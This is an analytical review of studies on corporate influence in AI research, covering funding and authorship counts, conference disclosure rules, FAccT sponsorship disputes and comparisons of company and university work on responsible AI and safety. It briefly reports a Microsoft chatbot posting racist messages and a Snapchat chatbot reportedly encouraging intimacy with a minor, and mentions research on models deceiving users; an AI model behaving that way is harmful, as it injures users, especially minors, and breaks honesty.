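Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular, meaning that it tends to cite other company-funded research. The share of its citations that went to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for all three funding groups. That average includes the company-funded group itself, so the gap between that group and the average of the other two is 3 points.

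The other two groups, however, each favoured their own kind by more than 2 points. On this measure company-funded papers were the least insular of the three, although the paper has "Greater Insularity" in its title. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other groups, because papers with public or non-profit funding make up half the total and so have more room to exceed an average by several points. Every group showed a mild preference for similar work, but it is unclear which group's preference was strongest after accounting for size.

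The title also mentions a "Larger Recency Bias". Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding and just over 5 years for unfunded papers. The gap of about three months between company-funded and unfunded papers is too small to show much about how companies affect research.

### Company authors in language research

Bosten and Kleinberg, who counted employers rather than funding, started with 66,924 language-processing papers from 2000 to 2024 and kept 58,687 after removing those with missing or garbled affiliations and other faulty files. They sorted affiliations with a list of company names and endings such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and checked and revised the list as they went.

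The share of papers with a company author stayed below 25% from 2002 until 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the two largest conferences in the field, had a company author, compared with 18% at workshops.

Larger teams explain some of the growth. The average number of authors per paper rose from 3.2 in 2018 to 3.9 in 2022. If one author in ten worked for a company and teams formed at random, that change alone would raise the share of company-linked papers from about 29% to 34%. Colleagues tend to write together, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it is still large enough that the rise to 36% does not show an equal rise in companies' share of the work.

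Bosten and Kleinberg write that a conflict of interest exists whenever an academic also holds a company affiliation, but they count every paper with a company author as a conflict. Their count therefore includes papers on which a professor worked with a company employee and neither had two employers. An earlier survey they cite found that fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company, so most of the papers they counted are probably ordinary collaborations. These may still deserve scrutiny, but readers can see the company's name under the title. Bosten and Kleinberg do not claim that such ties are harmful in themselves, and they suggest having authors declare their interests when they submit a paper.

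### What conferences required in 2026

Two of the main machine learning conferences now require a public declaration of funding. NeurIPS has had one since at least 2020, when its *Funding Transparency Statement* covered both the funding behind a paper and other financial relationships that might seem to influence it. NeurIPS (2026) keeps both parts and covers the 36 months before submission. Authors must include donated computing power, part-time jobs, lecture fees and similar benefits, whatever the amount, but need not repeat an employer already listed as their main affiliation. The statement appears only in the final version of an accepted paper, since it could reveal the authors' identities to reviewers.

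ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose financial conflicts when they submit a paper, such as industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product. The programme chairs and integrity chair see these disclosures. Reviewers normally do not, but the chairs may share limited details with them if they think it matters. Accepted papers must include a brief public statement of relevant conflicts and sources of financial support. Unlike NeurIPS, ICML does not specify how far back disclosures must go, so authors have to judge whether a grant from five years ago is relevant.

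In its 2026 author guidelines, CVPR asks about conflicts only to keep authors' colleagues and close contacts from reviewing their papers. The guidelines do not require a statement of funding or competing interests.

The rules for language processing are similar. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest confidentially and allows, but does not require, them to name funders in the acknowledgements. ACL defines a conflict of interest as a link between a reviewer and an author, such as a shared employer or a joint paper in the past five years. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language conferences, requires a limitations section and a responsible research checklist, but no public statement about money. The gap that Bosten and Kleinberg complained of still existed in late 2026.

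Even the NeurIPS rule would leave out many of the ties the Abdallas counted, because a fellowship from ten years ago falls well outside the 36 months. The rule also depends on authors to report their ties fully. CVs have revealed company funding that published statements left out in social media research. None of the three large counts can show how well the NeurIPS rule works, because the first ended in 2019, Gnewuch and Ruas had no NeurIPS papers in their version of Scopus, and Bosten and Kleinberg studied only language research.

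## Company authors and sponsors at the FAccT conference

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the main academic meeting for research on the harm algorithms do and how to prevent it. Much of that research is about the products of companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies also help fund the conference and employ some of its authors and organisers.

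FAccT grew out of workshops held at machine learning conferences from 2014 onwards (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026, *Taking Stock at FAccT*). In 2018 it became a separate conference under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. It received a record 985 papers for its 2026 meeting in Montréal, up from 812 the year before (FAccT, 2026).

### Who pays and what they get

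The table lists sponsors for 2019, 2021 and 2025. The names for 2019 and 2021 come from *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), and the names for 2025 come from *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (ACM, 2025).

| Year | Companies | Foundations and research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Knight Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Schmidt Futures |
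| 2021 | Facebook, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Sloan Foundation, Vector Institute |
| 2025 | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok | Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy Data Science & Security |

Companies were five of FAccT's eleven sponsors in 2019, six of eleven in 2021 and seven of nine in 2025. Young and colleagues call them the conference's primary sponsors. That was not true by number in 2019, though companies may have given more money each than the other sponsors. Some of those other sponsors also have ties to the industry, including Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-founded.

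FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* sets five levels of support, from $10,000 to $75,000. The lowest buys a mention from the stage, a small logo on the website and one free registration. The highest adds a larger logo, signs at the venue, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. If the nine sponsors of 2025 paid these rates, they gave between $90,000 and $675,000 in total. The organisers present the budget at the conference's town hall meeting and later post the final figures on its Slack channel.

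Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers, prizes or committees, and they can't buy a place in the programme or choose how FAccT spends their money. Sponsorship money goes into a general fund that pays for travel grants and for cheaper registration for PhD students, researchers from poorer countries and civil society groups.

The steering committee can block a sponsor, but the rules make this difficult. Members have at least a week to object, and two objections trigger a vote. Each objection must give evidence that money from that particular sponsor would impede FAccT's mission, so a general objection to Big Tech funding does not count. If more than half the committee votes, the sponsor is accepted unless a majority votes against it. The published procedure does not require members to step aside when the proposed sponsor is their own employer. In 2022, Young and colleagues counted at least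 nine steering committee members who worked for technology companies.

### The suspension of Google in 2021

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. FAccT published the paper the following March. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. A little over a week later, the conference confirmed that it had suspended Google as a sponsor, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. Inside Higher Ed reported that the ACM had been under pressure to respond. Michael Ekstrand, an organiser, said the executive committee thought a pause was "in the best interests of the community", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google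 sponsorship after ethics experts exit*.

Young and colleagues still list "Google DeepMind" among the 2021 sponsors, despite Google's suspension. DeepMind was then a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, so if their list is right, FAccT suspended one Alphabet company and kept another. FAccT had already chosen its papers when it dropped Google, so the 2021 programme can't show whether losing Google's money would change what the conference accepts.

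The approval procedure was the lasting result. FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits* introduced the committee vote for 2022 as a "short-term process" while a working group reviewed the policy. The later policy, labelled as reviewed in 2023 by Barocas and Hildebrandt, has the same voting rule. Solon Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft regularly sponsors the conference. The organisers had worried about sponsors well before the dispute with Google. The 2019 version of the policy, FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, referred to "serious concerns" about the conference's independence and the legitimacy it might lend to sponsors, but the later policy omits the word "serious".

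### The charge of corporate capture

"Corporate capture" adapts the older term "regulatory capture", which describes an agency that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Young and colleagues never define corporate capture in a sentence, but they use it for a situation in which companies pay for the conference and help run it, the conference then neglects the people their products harm, and the companies gain a reputation for caring about ethics. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes industry capture more narrowly, as companies strategically funding research or public campaigns to serve their own agenda, which requires intent. Capture in Young and colleagues' sense could happen without anyone planning it, but it requires an effect on the research, and a list of sponsors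 is not evidence of such an effect.

Their main evidence is a single 2021 paper, in which Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited hiring software made by Pymetrics. The software scores job applicants by how closely their test results resemble those of an employer's successful staff. The audit found that the software met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. For instance, if half of male applicants pass, at least 40% of female applicants must pass.

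Pymetrics funded the Northeastern team and defined the audit's scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The published version disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit, and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues reply that reviewers may not have known any of this, because FAccT hid authors' names from them and did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. They also doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit.

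That last point is a guess. Their complaint about scope is stronger, because software can pass the four-fifths rule and still be unfair in ways the audit did not examine. Their claim that Pymetrics later used FAccT's acceptance in its marketing is weaker. The company page they cite for the words "independently audited" dates from May 2020, ten months before the conference. It shows that Pymetrics advertised the audit, but not that it used FAccT's name to do so.

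The Pymetrics paper shows that a company could pay for an audit of its own product, help write the paper about it and have that paper published in FAccT's proceedings. Young and colleagues do not say how many other papers were like it, and they don't count papers with company authors, as other researchers have. They cite two studies of professional meetings in medicine, which found that every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor, but they give no such figure for FAccT.

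There is also evidence against the strong form of Young and colleagues' claim, that capture "forecloses critique". FAccT published the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google, and a year later it published their attack on FAccT itself. Their answer is that critical scholars lend credibility to everything else in the proceedings, including work they would never endorse. This may well be true, but it makes capture hard to disprove, since both rejecting and publishing critical papers would count as signs of it.

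Young and two co-authors make three main proposals. The first is that FAccT, which was already tightening disclosure on individual papers in 2022, should also press the ACM to build a registry of funding for whole laboratories and departments, because many researchers, especially students, don't know where their money comes from. The second is that activists and advocates should make up far more of the conference, perhaps a majority. The third is that the programme should include open debates, an idea they take from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that suppressing conflict tends to favour the powerful. They do not ask FAccT to refuse company money, although they write that a conference funded and led by technology companies is badly placed to examine those companies' products. Young disclosed a recent internship at Microsoft Research, and all three authors disclosed a social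 connection to the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

### What people at FAccT think

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic and method, and sent a questionnaire to 918 of its authors, reviewers and organisers. Sixty (6.5%) replied, and 42 of them answered the open questions about criticisms and improvements.

Industry influence was one of two major themes in comments on how FAccT is run. One person wanted the conference to be more careful about giving key positions to researchers from big companies. Another said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". A third feared that companies would gain false legitimacy by adopting the easy parts of the research. Suggested remedies included stricter funding disclosures and fewer company researchers on the organising committee.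 Others defended a role for industry. One hoped FAccT would find a way for companies to contribute meaningfully, because they employ many good researchers, despite "the poor dynamics we've read about in the past year".

Young and colleagues cite these replies as proof of a focus shared across the community. The replies are weak evidence for that, because they came from 42 volunteers whom Laufer and colleagues had asked for criticisms and who were probably writing with the Google affair fresh in mind. The respondents also didn't all think criticism was lacking, and one complained that FAccT scholarship had become "all about" it.

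The papers leaned heavily towards machine learning and quantitative work on fairness, at the expense of policy and governance. A company preference for technical fixes over regulation could explain this, but so could the conference's origins in machine learning workshops, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

At FAccT's 2025 town hall, someone who criticised corporate funding received a standing ovation. Dudy and colleagues, who were there, ran an online vote that summer on statements that community members had written. Of those who voted on refusing sponsorship from big corporations, 34% agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest passed. More voters supported than opposed taking only the minimum industry money needed to operate (38% to 28%). But 72% opposed reducing FAccT's reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees.

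The vote drew 128 people, who chose to take part and could in principle have voted more than once, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that the ovation overstated the agreement in the room. They also show where the dependence lies: the people who would lose most if the companies left are those who need a grant to attend. Dudy and colleagues report 72% support for scrutinising the prominence of corporate papers, but the same statement also called for including more people and topics from outside the US and Europe, so the vote can't be read as a verdict on companies. (Their own project used computing power donated by Google.)

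### How FAccT compares with other conferences

In *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, Wang (2026) found that 168 of 172 leading conferences had company sponsors at some point between 2000 and 2024. Wang counted 19,124 sponsorships across 2,670 editions, or about seven per edition. FAccT's five to seven companies are therefore close to the average, though a few conferences with far more sponsors raise it. CVPR, the computer vision conference, had more than 100 in 2017.

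Like FAccT, the language-processing society ACL bars sponsors from any say over papers, speakers and committees, and its rules use nearly the same words. For 2025, ACL's *Sponsors* page lists ten companies at the top sponsorship level alone, including Google and Meta.

FAccT differed from other computer science conferences in its foundation funding. According to the Princeton post, the US National Science Foundation was the only donor from outside the technology industry among the most frequent and generous supporters of the top 25 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. Foundations and institutes made up about half of FAccT's sponsors in 2019 and 2021. By 2025, seven of its nine sponsors were companies, which makes it look more like the rest of the field.

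Wang treats sponsorship as a company's public endorsement of a conference and uses it to rank conferences by quality. Young and colleagues interpret similar sponsor lists as a sign of corporate capture. The lists can support either reading because they show only who gave money and received publicity in return.

### Who decides on the papers

In a comment on the Princeton post, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that it offered no evidence that companies control research. He suggested that companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' agenda instead. He also said that registration fees covered the core costs of the conferences he had worked on, so they could survive without sponsors. He made an exception for research on power and the social effects of AI, which includes much of FAccT's work, because he thought academics in that area must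 act as a counterweight to industry.

Another commenter pointed out that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring conferences. Hiring also gives companies more direct influence at FAccT, because their staff help choose the papers. FAccT lists a Google employee as one of its four programme chairs for 2026. Of the 125 area chairs, who oversee paper reviews, 23 work for technology companies, including eight at Google and four at Microsoft.

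FAccT's sponsorship policy requires authors to declare their relationships with institutions and potential reviewers. This should keep Google staff from judging their colleagues' work. The policy does not cover a Google employee who handles a paper criticising Google by authors with no link to the company. Testing whether this affects decisions would require comparing how company and university chairs decided on similar papers, including rejected ones. Lists of sponsors and organisers do not include rejected papers.

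A chair's employer is a poor guide to the chair's views. Margaret Mitchell is one of the 23 and now works for Hugging Face, another AI company. Christo Wilson and P. M. Krafft, who took opposite sides in the argument over Pymetrics, are both area chairs.

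## What companies publish on responsible AI

Company staff also publish at the ethics conferences that their employers sponsor. Between 2018 and 2022, about one paper in five at FAccT and two similar conferences had an author from a company. Young and colleagues worry that companies have too much influence over AI ethics research. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Ahmed, Das and colleagues worry that companies contribute too little to the field and neglect its moral and social questions. Both could be right, since a few companies could dominate a field that most companies ignore.

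Nur Ahmed, then at MIT, posted the study with Amit Das, Kirsten Martin and Kawshik Banerjee in May 2024, and they revised it in January 2026. It is the largest comparison of what companies and universities publish on responsible AI. They use the term for research on the ethical and social effects of AI, including how to design systems better and whether to use AI at all in a given situation. (They thank people at DeepMind, Spotify, Microsoft and Google for comments, so the script that searched NeurIPS acknowledgements would have linked this paper to companies too.)

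They want companies to publish more, partly because peer review lets outsiders see how a company weighs ethics against profit. They also argue that companies that do research are better at finding and using other people's research, an ability that management scholars call absorptive capacity.

### The sample and the classifier

The study covers 1,771 companies, each with at least one US patent in AI. It leaves out start-ups without such a patent, however much they publish. The group is still much broader than Big Tech. Even the 100 companies with the most AI papers include oil, car and drug companies, according to the appendix of the January 2026 version.

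Ahmed and colleagues used Scopus to collect all 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from these companies between 2010 and 2022, on any subject. They did the same for 100 leading universities in computer science and got 5,265,419 papers. The universities were chosen for computer science, but the papers come from every department, including medicine, law and philosophy.

The researchers trained software to pick out the papers on responsible AI from six million abstracts. They gave it 930 papers as examples, drawn from three conferences: FAccT, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and EAAMO (on fairness and access in algorithms). They also gave it 6,425 papers on other subjects, from leading AI conferences and journals, as counterexamples.

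Two programs then scored each paper between 0 and 1. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, scored the abstract. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored the title together with the name of the journal or conference. A paper counted as responsible AI research if the weighted average of the two scores, 70% SciBERT and 30% XGBoost, exceeded 0.5.

Suppose an abstract scores 0.6. If the title and conference name score 0.9, the total is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 and the paper counts. If they score 0.1, the total is 0.45 and it doesn't. Every positive example came from one of three conferences, so the software may have given a lot of weight to their names. It could then miss a company's fairness paper at NeurIPS but accept the same paper at FAccT. Since companies publish more at general AI conferences, this would make them look less interested in ethics than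 they are.

The researchers guarded against such problems by retraining the software separately on journal papers and on conference papers. They also repeated the count using more than 170 keywords from eight experts, a method that ignores where a paper appeared. Companies still published much less on responsible AI than universities did. But keyword searches can also pick up unrelated papers. In one of the researchers' examples, a search for "fairness" finds a paper on sharing WiFi capacity fairly.

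The accuracy figures offer limited reassurance because responsible AI papers are very rare in this collection. The software found about 11,000 written entirely by company authors or entirely by university authors, roughly one in 550 of all the papers, so a program that rejected everything would be right more than 99% of the time on a random sample. On test papers, SciBERT alone was right 99.3% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged papers that were relevant and the share of relevant papers that were flagged, was 0.88 out of 1. The researchers also checked 500 randomly chosen results by hand and found 92.4% correct. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 500 papers the software had accepted, and whether it made more mistakes on company papers or on university papers.

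### How many companies publish

Most of the 1,771 companies with AI patents published no AI research. Of the 519 that had published at least one AI paper, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI.

| Companies | Number | At least one responsible AI paper | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI patent | 1,771 | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| With an AI patent and an AI paper | 519 | 34.5% | 11.2% |

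Both rows count the same companies, the roughly 179 that had published at least one responsible AI paper. They make up 10.1% of all 1,771 companies and 34.5% of the 519 that had published any AI research. The lower row is a much better guide to what companies choose to study, because it leaves out the 1,252 companies that published no AI research and so were unlikely to publish on AI ethics.

In the 2024 version, Ahmed and colleagues emphasised that nearly 90% of AI companies with patents did no responsible AI research. They called it "even more alarming" that only 11.2% of companies with AI papers did a substantial amount. The 2026 version uses milder language and gives a figure of 34.5%. The underlying numbers are the same: 34.5% combines the 11.2% with five or more responsible AI papers and the 23.3% with one to four.

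The older figures are also the ones people cite. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ahmed (2024) wrote that only about 11.2% of the 519 companies "are involved in responsible AI research". But 11.2% is the share with at least five papers, and the share with any involvement is three times as high.

The five-paper threshold also works against small companies. The researchers draw a line on their charts where responsible AI papers equal 2.5% of a company's AI papers. At that rate, a company would need 200 AI papers to reach five on responsible AI. Many companies will have published far fewer than 200 in 13 years, so they would miss the threshold even if they cared about ethics as much as a typical university does.

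The comparison of the top 100 companies with the 100 universities avoids this problem, because all of them publish a lot. The companies were about level with the universities in AI research generally, but their responsible AI output grew more slowly as their AI output rose. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers weighted papers by citations. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years plus one, so a five-year-old paper with 60 citations scored 10. Some companies did better on this measure, which may mean they publish only their best work.

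These counts leave out work that companies posted only on their own websites, as the newer AI developers often do. They also end in 2022, just before chatbots became mass products, and the 34.5% could have risen or fallen since then. Strauss and colleagues found that alignment research has become a large part of what AI companies publish, but Ahmed and colleagues list layoffs in companies' responsible AI teams and cite a report that these teams lost a disproportionate share of their staff.

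### Company authors at ethics conferences

The conference data cover fewer papers, but the researchers classified the authors' affiliations by hand rather than with the software. They found 851 papers at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO from 2018 to 2022. Each year, between 20% and 23% had at least one author from a company. At ten leading general AI conferences, the share rose from 29% to 37% over the same years.

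The pattern was similar under fractional counting. Company authors' share doubled at general conferences and stayed about the same at ethics conferences, so larger teams can't explain the difference. Companies' share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences also stayed about the same, which suggests that companies had not simply moved their ethics research there.

In a broader set of 36,022 papers that matched the experts' keywords, at most about 15% each year had company authors. Ahmed and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, which reported a 71% rise in one year in company co-authored papers at leading ethics conferences. That rise is compatible with a flat share if the conferences were growing quickly, so the growth figure alone could easily make readers think companies were coming to dominate the field.

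The number of companies publishing at each conference is a less useful measure of their interest in ethics. More than 250 companies had papers at each of the ten general conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and 6 at EAAMO. But the general conferences published 63,526 papers between them in those five years, about 75 times as many as the ethics conferences, so they would attract more companies even if companies were just as interested in ethics.

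A footnote in the 2024 version mentions a "downward trend" in company participation at FAccT in 2023, but the 2026 version describes a trend similar to that of earlier years. Data from one conference can't settle whether participation declined, but the evidence for a decline is weaker than the 2024 version suggested.

Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three ethics conferences had a company author, more than twice the companies' share of all papers. Google had ten of these papers and Microsoft nine. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that company research on ethics is not just for show. The citations are good evidence that other researchers found the work useful, though a paper can be useful without being critical of anyone. Only 6 of the 25 papers had no co-authors from outside companies, so most of this influence came through collaboration.

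The 2024 version adds that nine of the 25 papers had authors who had since left their employers or been dismissed. The researchers dropped this sentence from the 2026 version. The figure might suggest that companies get rid of their best-known ethics researchers, but people in technology change jobs often, and the study did not compare these authors with other company researchers.

### What companies write about

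To compare topics, Ahmed and colleagues took the papers whose abstracts their software had labelled as responsible AI and kept the 391 written entirely by company researchers and the 10,408 written entirely by university researchers. They sorted these papers by topic using several methods.

The first was k-means clustering, which groups similar abstracts. The software turns each abstract into a list of numbers, one for each word, with higher numbers for words that are common in that abstract but rare in the others. Abstracts that use the same distinctive words get similar lists, which the software treats as nearby points. It starts with ten centres, assigns each abstract to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers then read each group's most typical words and give it a name, such as "privacy".

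Clustering puts each abstract in exactly one group. Structural topic modelling, the second method, treats each abstract as a mixture of topics, such as 60% privacy and 40% accuracy. It finds topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, then estimates how much of each topic appears in company and university abstracts. The third method counts the abstracts that contain certain terms.

| Method | Companies emphasise | Universities emphasise | Similar in both |
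|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Explainable AI, human–AI interaction, algorithmic fairness | Human-centred AI, ethical and moral concerns, equitable AI | Bias, privacy, data governance |
| Topic modelling | Developing models, accuracy, algorithmic fairness | Ethical and moral concerns, accountability, effects on society, equitable AI | Privacy |
| Term counts | Explainable AI | Human rights, the environment, doing good | Avoiding harm |

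Explainable AI covers methods that show why a model produced a given result. Algorithmic fairness here mostly means measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups of people. An engineer can work on both without asking whether anyone should use the model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that companies prefer these topics because they help sell products and satisfy regulators. Research on AI's energy use does neither, and companies published relatively little of it.

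The broad pattern held when the researchers changed the number of groups or topics, when they compared the company papers with a random sample of 400 university papers, and when they looked only at papers from the three ethics conferences. At those conferences, company papers made limited use of the phrases "criminal justice" and "implicit bias", as expected. But they also made limited use of "fairness metrics", which fits the pattern badly because it is among the subject's most technical terms.

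The sample of 391 papers is large enough to detect big differences. If 5% of company papers mentioned human rights, for example, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But the sample averages only 30 papers a year, which is too small to show trends reliably. The main text of the 2026 version reports that companies' topics narrowed over time, but the appendix reports that they broadened, and neither claim should carry much weight.

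Leaving out mixed teams has a larger effect. The researchers had a good reason to do this, since it kept the two groups' writing separate, but mixed teams produce most company-linked research on ethics. Of the 851 papers at the three conferences, the study's patent data list 160 with a company author and 802 with a university author. These add up to 962, so at least 111 papers, or 69% of the company papers, must have had both. The topic comparison would exclude all of them. If company researchers work on human rights mainly with academics, the study would make them appear to neglect it. If academics choose safer topics when they work with companies, the comparison would not capture that either.

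### Companies against whole universities

The study's biggest weakness is that it compares companies with entire universities. Most company researchers in AI are probably computer scientists or engineers. Universities also employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists, whose job is to write about morality, rights and society, and the study includes their papers.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A company and a university's computer science department each publish 1,000 AI papers, including 15 on responsible AI, all about technical fairness. The university's law and philosophy departments add another 15 papers on AI and human rights. Responsible AI then makes up 1.5% of the company's AI papers and about 3% of the university's. Half of the university's responsible AI papers are about human rights, and none of the company's are. These differences come entirely from the law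 and philosophy papers, because the computer scientists in both places did the same research.

Some of the study's results suggest this is happening. The gap between companies and universities was wider in journals than at conferences. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, while philosophers, lawyers and social scientists publish mainly in journals. At the ten general AI conferences, where most company and university authors are computer scientists, the two groups worked on largely the same topics. Ahmed and colleagues see this as a sign that company research is narrow only in responsible AI. It could equally mean that computer scientists have similar interests wherever they work. An earlier comparison at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR likewise found no clear difference in how often company and academic papers used terms for social impact.

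Some of the university papers may not be about AI at all. In the appendix of the 2026 version, the words that define several university topics include "poverty", "housing" and "police". These could come from studies of algorithms that predict crime or allocate housing, or from ordinary sociology papers included by mistake. The software was trained to recognise responsible AI from ethics papers, which often use such words, with AI papers as the main contrast. A sociology paper about policing could therefore look more like an ethics paper than an AI paper. Universities publish thousands of such sociology papers and companies publish almost none, so these mistakes would inflate both the universities' output and their apparent interest in society.

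The pattern also appeared at the three ethics conferences, where nearly every paper is about AI. This is the best reply to the objection. It deals with the stray sociology papers but only partly with the mix of disciplines, because these conferences also attract lawyers and social scientists. Their presence could also help explain why companies have a smaller share of papers there than at general AI conferences. A fairer test would compare company researchers with university computer scientists who have similar training and publish at the same conferences. This should be possible for at least some of the papers, because the researchers already had the affiliations, which often name the department.

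The finding can still be right as a description despite this objection. Papers written entirely by company staff do seem to say less about human rights, moral questions and the environment. Companies could hire more philosophers and lawyers to do research, but mostly haven't. Someone who learnt about AI ethics only from company papers would get a rather technical picture. But the comparison can't show that taking a job at a company makes a researcher lose interest in non-technical questions.

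### Patents that cite responsible AI research

To find out whether companies use this research in their products, Ahmed and colleagues also looked at patents, which cite earlier work that the invention builds on or resembles. For example, an IBM patent for detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites an AIES paper on the ethics of dialogue systems.

They matched their papers against a database of 32.7 million citations from US patents to scientific papers. The table shows the number of papers from 2010 onwards that at least one patent had cited. A paper with both company and university authors can appear in both columns.

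| Papers cited | With a company author | With a university author |
|---|---|---|
| **By any US patent, to 2022** | | |
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Other AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Not about AI | 26,970 | 140,508 |
| **By AI patents only, to 2018** | | |
| Responsible AI | 3 | 17 |
| Other AI | 1,438 | 1,949 |
| Not about AI | 908 | 2,541 |

The researchers conclude that companies barely integrate responsible AI research into their products. But the raw counts, 88 against 7,532, exaggerate the gap because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. The company data include about 3,500 responsible AI papers from the ethics conferences and the keyword search alone, so patents cited at most about 2.5% of companies' responsible AI papers, compared with 5.1% of all company papers. For university papers, the figures are at most 1.3% and 2.9%. On this rough calculation, patents cite a responsible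 AI paper about half as often as the average paper, which is still a real difference.

Timing partly explains the rest. Research takes years to reach a patent, and the patent office takes years to approve one. FAccT and AIES began in 2018, the year the AI patent data end, so the 3 and 17 in the lower half of the table could hardly have been much higher. Ahmed and colleagues accept that the delay could lead them to underestimate the use of this research, but note that AI patents did cite some recent papers on other subjects.

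Patents also capture only some of the ways a company might act on ethics research. A company can patent a method for detecting bias, but not a decision to keep a face recognition product off the market or to consult the people a system will affect, which are the kinds of results one would hope for from research on human rights. Patent citations are therefore most likely to reflect the technical work that companies already favour.

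IBM, Microsoft and Google held the most patents citing responsible AI papers, and they were also among the companies that published the most on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues take this as support for absorptive capacity, the idea that doing research helps a company use it. That may well be true, but these companies are also very large and hold many patents, so they would probably rank near the top of any such list.

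They also argue that companies are slow to deal with harm because they take too little part in this research. Their examples are a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and a Snapchat chatbot that reportedly encouraged physical intimacy with a minor in 2023. Two failures can't show whether companies that publish more on ethics build safer products, and Microsoft later became one of the main contributors to the field.

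The 2026 version cites a follow-up to the patent analysis, a working paper from the same year by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, which adds regulation to the explanation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of empirical research, independently supports the idea that regulation matters. It found that several studies describe compliance as a powerful way to get companies to invest in responsible AI. Employees who want money for such work often point to legal risk, citing both existing and upcoming rules. This works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Regulation would also help explain why company papers favour explainability, which regulators often ask for, over questions that no law yet requires a company to answer.

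## Safety research from AI companies and universities

AI companies publish relatively little on ethics, but they focus on safety more than universities do. Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of company papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, as safety and reliability research, compared with 12% of university papers. Their definition covers any work that finds or reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable, on topics from racial bias to the risk of a model deceiving its users.

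### The sample and the sorting

The study covers January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from their five AI developers and from six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They also added papers and research blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which they counted as generative AI research. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, which may explain why Meta has the same number of papers in the data as the much smaller OpenAI (64 each after fractional counting).

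In this study, "Google DeepMind" means all of Google. It accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 63%, so the results for companies are largely results for Google.

The table's row for "all generative AI" must mean all other generative AI papers, because it adds up to 8,261, and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives the full total of 9,439. After fractional counting, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers were on safety (about 17%), as were 438 of the universities' 3,578 (about 12%). Dividing by the row as labelled would wrongly give 20% and 14%.

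To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept only those containing at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "control" and "testing". This removed about half. They then used one of OpenAI's language models to screen the remaining titles and abstracts, which removed about two-thirds of those papers, and to sort the rest into eight categories, with each paper in only one. Unlike Ahmed and colleagues, they don't report checking their labels against human judgments.

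### A lead built on a few papers

The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but had more citations, 119,845 against 78,858. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Google had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had more citations than any of the six universities.

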